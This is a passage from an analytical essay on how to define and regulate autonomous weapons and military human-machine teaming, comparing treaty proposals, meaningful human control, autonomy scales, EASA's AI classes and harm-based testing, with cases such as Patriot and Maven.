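- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

Patriot in automatic mode fails the third condition, because its crew can stop an engagement. A munition that hunts radar trucks without a radio link might meet the first three, but it attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. It is hard to think of a weapon in service that meets all five conditions, or of an army that would want one. China argued that governments should not prejudge the discussion in a way that held back AI technology. A ban limited to weapons that meet all five conditions would avoid that,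 and China could support it without giving up any weapon it was likely to build. China has since joined the consensus on the September text, whose definition omits the last three conditions, though the text does not commit China to accepting that definition in a treaty.

The United States defines autonomous weapons by function, much as the ICRC does, but objects to basing a treaty on that definition. In a submission to the UN, it said its definition was meant to describe weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which armed forces had used "for decades without controversy". That claim is doubtful for Aegis, because the USS Vincennes, which carried the system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An agreement that treated such weapons as suspect would remove defences that already protect ships.

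The American case also rests on how weapons are used. The United States (2020) gave the example of a tank-hunting missile that changes from semi-autonomous to autonomous if the operator lets it find its own target. It concludes that existing law on how forces attack, together with each country's own policy, is a better way to regulate such weapons than a ban on a type of weapon.

The example is sound, but it doesn't fully support the US position. A treaty can also regulate use, as both of the ICRC's proposed rules do. A government can also easily change its national policy, and other governments would have no say in it.

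### What meaningful human control would require

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states and campaigners want it in a treaty. The standard requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had too little information for their control to be meaningful.

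In practice, a commander would need to know what the weapon will attack, how often it attacks the wrong target, and who else is in the area. The commander would also have to limit where and how long it operates. Someone should be able to cancel the attack if feasible.

A time limit can do much to ensure that what a commander knew at launch still holds when the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander sees no civilian vehicles on a stretch of road and releases a munition that has no radio link. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, six an hour on average, the chance that none has arrived is about 61 per cent after five minutes and only 14 per cent after 20. The commander's observation is useful for the first few minutes of the attack, but by the last few the commander is close to guessing. A longer flight might be acceptable if the munition had a working video link, since someone could check the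 road again before it struck.

The September text pairs "control" with "human judgement", a term closer to the American standard. Governments already disagree about what these terms require. Turkey stated for the record that neither term creates a new legal standard or demands constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that machines could still act by themselves within limits a person had authorised beforehand, for example to navigate or protect themselves. On that reading, the 20-minute flight might be acceptable even if nobody asked who had driven into the area.

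The researcher Kate Devitt used a rival phrase, "meaningful human command", as the title of a 2023 chapter. Under this approach, a person would make the main decision before the launch. The chapter drew on the directives patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander would similarly write down what an autonomous system may do when there is no time to ask, and would be accountable for the result.

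"Command" describes a person's relationship to a jammed drone more accurately than "control" does, because nobody can control a machine they cannot reach. Requiring command would also make clear who is responsible, which helps after an accident. But a commander could meet that requirement by signing a careful order without ever looking at the area where the drone would operate. Replacing "control" with "command" would therefore weaken the rule unless the same limits on targets, area and time applied, in which case the choice of word would matter much less.

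### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many states must already check new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision.

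The words "some or all" make the review depend heavily on testing, because a munition accurate enough to use lawfully in a desert may not be accurate enough to use lawfully in a city.

The duty to review weapons has gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy. Turkey told the expert group that each state would conduct the reviews mentioned in the September text according to its own obligations.

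Whether a review must cover decision-support software is unsettled. Software that picks targets is arguably a means of warfare because it helps determine who dies, but maps and radios do too, and nobody reviews those as weapons. That objection probably prevails when a person approves the software's proposals, but the September definition could change the answer for some networks. If software can pass a target straight to a launcher, the two are arguably "operating together" as one weapon, and Sari thought that even assets that are not weapons might then need review.

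The chair's insistence on capability has practical consequences. A targeting network might have a setting that lets a commander switch off human approval during a heavy attack. Even if the commander never uses the setting, the network can select and engage targets without a person, so on a literal reading it is an autonomous weapon from the day it is installed. It would no longer be one if the setting were removed. Governments that dislike this result will presumably try to change the wording before 2028.

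### What a treaty of this scope would leave alone

Carrier-landing software and automatic collision avoidance would be outside the treaty because they do not identify or engage targets, so delegates have had no reason to argue about them.

An unarmed reconnaissance swarm would also not count as an autonomous weapon if people used its map to choose targets. It might count as part of one if it sent targets to armed drones that attacked without human approval. The same camera drone could therefore be regulated in one unit but not in another, depending only on what it was connected to.

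Most targeting software would also fall outside the definition. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI that supports targeting decisions, although some participants thought such software raised similar concerns. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) makes much the same distinction in *What are LAWS?*. Its example of AI as an assistant is a vision system that points out objects to a human operator but cannot respond to them itself. The Pentagon describes Maven as doing the same on a very large scale.

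There is a reasonable case for leaving software that informs strikes out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have spent twelve years discussing weapons that choose their own targets and still have no treaty, and adding every program that informs a strike would give reluctant states another reason to refuse. Commanders who use such software must already do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. But that duty applied when American forces struck the school in Minab, and if people approved that strike, the treaty under discussion would have added nothing to the duty.

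## Ways of dividing the category, tested on the cases

No existing rule covers every system that militaries call a human-machine team. The table compares the main examples and shows the American rule that applies to each.

| System | What the machine decides | Can an error kill? | Time for a person to step in | Does its behaviour change after approval? | Main US rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
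| Autopilot and carrier-landing aid | How to move the controls to reach a setting or path the pilot chose | Yes, by a crash | Seconds near the ground, longer at height | Only with a new version | Airworthiness certification |
| Auto GCAS | When to take the controls and pull up | Yes, by a crash | A few seconds | Only with a new version | Airworthiness certification |
| Patriot in automatic mode | What a track is and whether to fire at it | Yes, directly | About a minute in the Tornado case | With a new version or new settings | Directive 3000.09, apparently without senior review |
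| Wingman with missiles | How to carry out a pilot's order | Yes, directly | Seconds, or none if the link fails | Yes, with each software update | Directive 3000.09 |
| Reconnaissance swarm | Which drone searches where, and what to report | Yes, if someone attacks on a wrong report | Until someone acts on the report | Yes, with updates or a new connection to weapons | No specific weapons rule |
| Maven | Which objects to show and how to rank weapons | Yes, if someone approves a wrong target | Minutes to days, depending on the pace of strikes | Yes, with new models and new data | The law of war and general AI principles |

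An error in any of these systems can contribute to a death, so whether a system can kill does not separate them. The rules are least specific for the swarm and Maven, although the behaviour of both can change a great deal after approval.

### Two errors that a single rule makes

If a law required a person to approve every action by a human-machine team, Auto GCAS would violate it whenever it rescued an unconscious pilot, and an autopilot would need approval many times a second. Maven would comply, because a commander approves every target. The rule would burden harmless automation without restricting software that influences lethal decisions.

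Making the rule stricter or looser does not solve this. A loose rule that let machines act whenever a person could stop them would allow autopilots, but also Patriot as the Army used it in 2003. Under a strict rule, every system would have to pass the tests for an autonomous weapon. Maven would then get proper scrutiny, but the tests would also apply to carrier-landing software, which airworthiness authorities already check. Officials therefore have to divide the category before they can write sensible rules for it.

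### Levels of autonomy

The most familiar way to divide machines is to rank them by how much they do without a person. Car makers use such a scale for self-driving vehicles, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts it to AI teammates of all kinds. The military cases in the table do not come from Mirsky and fit the scale only approximately.

| Level | What the machine does | Mirsky's example | Nearest military case |
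| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Repeats a fixed sequence without sensing anything | Factory robot arm | None of those above |
| 1 | Supports what a person does | Grammar checker that suggests corrections | Maven |
| 2 | Handles a well-defined part of the job | Robot vacuum cleaner | Autopilot |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | Surgical robot that stitches a wound | Auto GCAS |
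| 4 | Acts alone continuously, but a person can override it | Warehouse robot | Patriot in automatic mode |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Software that runs a farm from planting to harvest | None of those above |

The scale works well for Patriot. It puts the automatic mode near the top and the semi-automatic mode much lower, which reflects the difference in what happens if the crew do nothing.

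The scale works badly for Maven, which it places two levels below Auto GCAS. A regulator who demanded more evidence at each level would examine Auto GCAS, which steers F-16s away from mountains, more closely than Maven, which ranks targets for a war. The scale also has no obvious place for a munition that has no radio link and hunts radar trucks. The munition does not fit level 4 because nobody can override it, and it falls well short of level 5 because it has one narrow task.

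Adding levels would not help much. Mirsky also summarises an older scale for robots, by Beer and colleagues, which has ten levels from manual control to full automation, based on how a person and a robot share sensing, planning and acting. That scale could distinguish Maven from an autopilot more precisely, but it still measures who does the work and not how serious the consequences of an error would be.

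The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful to designers. One reason was that a machine performs several functions at once, and people may be closely involved in some and absent from others. An uncrewed wingman might keep itself stable without any help, choose its own route to a place the pilot named, and wait for permission before firing. A single level for the whole aircraft would not show that people control its firing more closely than its flying.

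Mirsky's own examples have the same problem. A guide dog acts at level 2 when it refuses an order to cross a busy road and at level 3 when it pulls its owner away from an obstacle, and it might do both on one walk.

The board's other main objection was that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. It found that developers who treated the levels as a roadmap had produced specific functions, when the military needed systems that could cope with surprises. Commanders made a similar mistake after the Tornado shootdown. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby lowered their autonomy on any of these scales, but the officer who later ordered them to "ready" did not expect one to fire.

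As a replacement, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at each system from three angles. Applied to Patriot, they would have raised useful questions:

- **Who in the chain of command does which part of the thinking?** Battalion headquarters and the batteries each controlled part of the decision to fire, and their settings combined badly.
- **How does the division of work change during a mission?** A crew that has watched an empty screen for hours may suddenly have a minute to judge a threat.
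- **What does the design give up?** Criteria broad enough to catch every kind of anti-radiation missile also caught a descending Tornado.

This is good advice for designers, but it does not sort systems into classes, so an official could not use it to decide which ones need senior review. The board's aim also differed from a regulator's, because it thought the Pentagon was making too little use of proven automation, such as automatic take-off and landing, and wanted to remove obstacles to it. Its criticism is a strong argument against buying "a level 4 drone" but a weaker one against a law that sets a level of human involvement for one clearly defined function, such as choosing a target.

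### Europe's classes for people working with AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept the idea of levels but based them on how much authority the person has over the machine, which answers part of the board's objection. Its March 2024 guidance separates assistance, human-AI teaming and advanced automation, and splits each in two. The military cases below are again only approximate matches, because EASA regulates civil aviation, not weapons.

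| Class | What the AI does | What the person can do | Nearest military case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A: augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Make every decision | Maven's labels on drone video |
| 1B: assistance | Helps with a decision | Make every decision | Maven's ranking of weapons |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Check every decision and stop every action | Wingman flying an ordered route |
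| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and adjusts who does what | Stop every action | Wingman that agrees a new plan with the pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | Override it for safety, after an alert | Large swarm with one operator |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts | Nothing, because nobody is involved | Munition without a radio link |

Only the two middle classes count as teaming, although the military uses the term for every class in the table. A virtual co-pilot would be in class 2B if it shared the pilot's goals, discussed the situation with the pilot and took on different tasks as the flight changed. These conditions are close to the strict research definition of a team.

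The classes are still changing. EASA (2026) listed an additional Level 0 in a paper for a September 2026 conference, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that covers Level 3 for the first time.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. The rules cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

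EASA's classes are most useful for distinguishing a pilot with one wingman from an operator with a hundred drones. The pilot may be able to check each of the wingman's decisions, while the swarm's operator can mostly just respond to alarms, yet the usual vocabulary puts both "on the loop". EASA's example of class 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

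EASA also classifies a system by the most it can do, and tells applicants to choose the higher class if in doubt. A drone with a mode for attacking on its own would get the class for that mode, even if its crew had orders never to use the mode. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which classifies systems partly by intended use.

The 2024 classes apply only to systems that use machine learning. Patriot, which killed three aircrew, would have no class, because people wrote its criteria for recognising a missile. The 2026 draft extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, but the agency had earlier said it was not targeting rule-based software that authorities had already certified.

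The treatment of Maven is a bigger problem for any army that wants to borrow the scheme. Under EASA's guidance, software can show only some of the possible options and still be in class 1B, with the person keeping full authority. Maven's users might therefore formally have full authority while choosing from a list that leaves out the best option. EASA warned in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also adjusts its requirements to the harm a failure could do, and an army would have to copy that adjustment along with the classes.

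### The task the machine performs

Rules can also be set by task, so that one aircraft comes under different rules for the different things it does. Airworthiness authorities would check how a wingman flies, and weapons reviewers would check how it chooses targets. This avoids the difficulty of assigning a single level to the whole aircraft.

The Pentagon took this approach in Directive 3000.09, later in the same year that the Defense Science Board advised against levels of autonomy. The software update that lets a loitering munition choose which trucks to attack shows why the approach is useful. A rule about selecting targets covers that change immediately, while a rule based on the vehicle or the size of the harm would not, because the munition and the damage from one explosion stay the same.

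Target selection is a less useful dividing line for Maven, because an attack involves several tasks before anyone selects a target. If sensors find 300 objects and the software displays 60, from which the commander picks ten, the software has rejected 240 and the commander only 50. A rule that starts with the commander's choice would not cover most of the narrowing.

The obvious remedy is to extend the rule to identifying and ranking targets. It would then include Maven and many reconnaissance swarms but still leave out autopilots. It would also include a drone that identifies survivors after a flood, unless the rule applied only when the results go to someone planning an attack.

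Officials should not divide tasks too finely. EASA warns applicants against classifying a system by its low-level functions, because some of them were never meant to have human supervision. A wingman, for example, adjusts its control surfaces many times a second without human approval. If that counted, every wingman would be in the highest class, and the class would give no information about its weapons. Officials should probably define tasks at the level at which commanders give orders, such as searching an area, identifying a vehicle or attacking it.

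### How bad the harm is and whether it can be undone

EASA applies to AI the aviation principle that the worse a failure could be, the more evidence of safety is needed. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would at first accept machine learning only in equipment below the most critical grades, because it did not yet have good enough ways to show that such software was safe in those grades.

Sorting by harm works well for a wingman that carries only sensors one day and missiles another, because the worst likely mistake is much more serious with missiles. A missile strike is also irreversible, while staff can correct a false report until somebody acts on it.

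An airliner's autopilot shows why severity alone is a poor test. The Asiana aircraft had 307 people on board, while the Tornado had two. Judged by the worst result of a single failure, an autopilot is far more dangerous than a Patriot missile, yet few people would want it to go through a weapons review.

The number of errors matters as much as the size of each one. Under American guidance, a failure that destroys an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With 300 people on board, that limit works out to an average of 0.3 deaths per million flight hours. If targeting software proposed 300 targets a day, staff wrongly approved 1 per cent of them, and each mistake killed one person, three people would die every day, although each error would be far less deadly than an airliner crash. The targeting figures are invented, but they show why a rule based on the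 worst single event would direct most effort to the wrong place.

Officials also need to know whether somebody is likely to catch an error in time. EASA's conference paper applies a useful principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. Under this principle, a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it should meet a standard that matches the risk if they rely on the output without such a check.

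For Maven, this would make the amount of testing depend on how a headquarters works. If an analyst confirms every target from a recent photograph, a wrong label will probably do little harm. If 20 people have to handle 1,000 targets in a day, they are relying on the software, and it should have to meet a much higher standard.

The word "independently" matters here. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other information to check the computer's symbol against. An officer who checked the school in Minab against the same outdated database would have confirmed the mistake.

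This seems a better way to decide how much testing a system needs than autonomy or severity alone, but reliance changes with use. A staff that checked every target during an exercise may stop doing so in the second week of a war, so officials would have to keep monitoring the headquarters after approving the software. Commanders would also have a reason to claim that their staff check everything.

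### Crewed and uncrewed platforms

The Pentagon is reorganising around the simpler distinction of whether a machine has a crew. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. Each armed service will also set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

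Smaller changes had already gone in the same direction. In April US Southern Command announced its own autonomous warfare command (DefenseScoop, 2026). By early July Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

Congress must approve the new joint command, because the law governs the creation of such headquarters. But according to the memo that sets the command's timetable, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

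There are good military reasons to group drones together. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Marks opening statement* cites a specialised Russian command that hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front, and argues that both owning the technology and organising it well matter. Wingmen and reconnaissance swarms also share practical problems, including jamming, repairs and a shortage of trained operators. In its memo, the Pentagon told officials to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December. A single headquarters could coordinate that kind of task well.

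The grouping is much less useful for deciding what needs strict rules. Maven has no vehicle, so it would presumably be left out, while a quadcopter that inspects bridges would be grouped with a munition that picks its own targets. Southern Command's description of its new organisation lists "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms" together, although the Pentagon's directive treats autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons very differently.

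Grouping by platform could also divide the team. The pilot who directs a drone wingman flies a crewed F-22, which belongs to the Air Force. If the new command managed the drone and the Air Force managed the cockpit display and the pilot's training, each could do its job properly and still leave the pilot unsure what the drone would do next.

The command may still be a good idea, since armies divide equipment among headquarters for many reasons besides safety. The risk is that the power to approve equipment will be divided the same way. DefenseScoop described a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command that would have special authority over testing. The Autonomous Warfare Command's mission includes helping to "rapidly build" uncrewed systems, so it would have a strong reason to approve them if it also judged whether they were ready.

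### Whether to keep the broad label

The best argument for keeping the term "human-machine teaming" is that people make similar mistakes with very different machines. The Asiana pilot and the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" both misunderstood what their automation would do in its current settings. A display that showed the settings and the effect of the next command could have helped either one. Engineers who studied only aircraft or only missiles could easily miss the similarity.

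Trust is another shared problem. People can trust machines too much or too little. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, found that human-machine teaming ran through the US military's different research programmes on autonomy and AI, but that research on trust had notable gaps. The study recommended research on trust in operational conditions and under varying stress. It also recommended joint research with allies, because people from different countries may trust the same machine differently, which could cause trouble when their forces fight together.

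The Pentagon's testers use the term in much the same way. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists human-machine teaming together with calibrated trust, or trust that matches the machine's reliability. It advises measuring both while engineers are still designing a system, to avoid costly changes later. Developers of an autopilot and of targeting software can both follow that advice.

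The same problem can need different solutions, however. A pilot can look out of the window and see that the runway is too close, but a Patriot crew may have only a screen. Training both to doubt their automation would not help the Patriot crew much unless it also had another source of information. The broad label is more useful for deciding what to study than for deciding what each crew should do.

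The case for dropping the term from regulation is that its scope would be unclear. None of the systems in the comparison table is a full team under the strictest research definition, so a law about human-machine teams might apply to nothing. The same law could apply to office software under the Atlantic Council's definition. A contractor could argue for whichever definition suited its product, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

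Supporters of a broad rule can reply that narrow rules leave gaps. Britain's old definition of an autonomous system excluded every weapon in existence, and the Pentagon's directive apparently excludes Maven. These are serious failures, but using the word "team" would not have fixed either. Legislators can close such gaps by naming the activity that worries them, as the House of Representatives did when it proposed rules for AI that influences decisions about force. That wording still needs limits, but people can look for evidence that a program influences a strike by checking its outputs and asking the staff who use it, which is much easier than deciding whether the program is a teammate.
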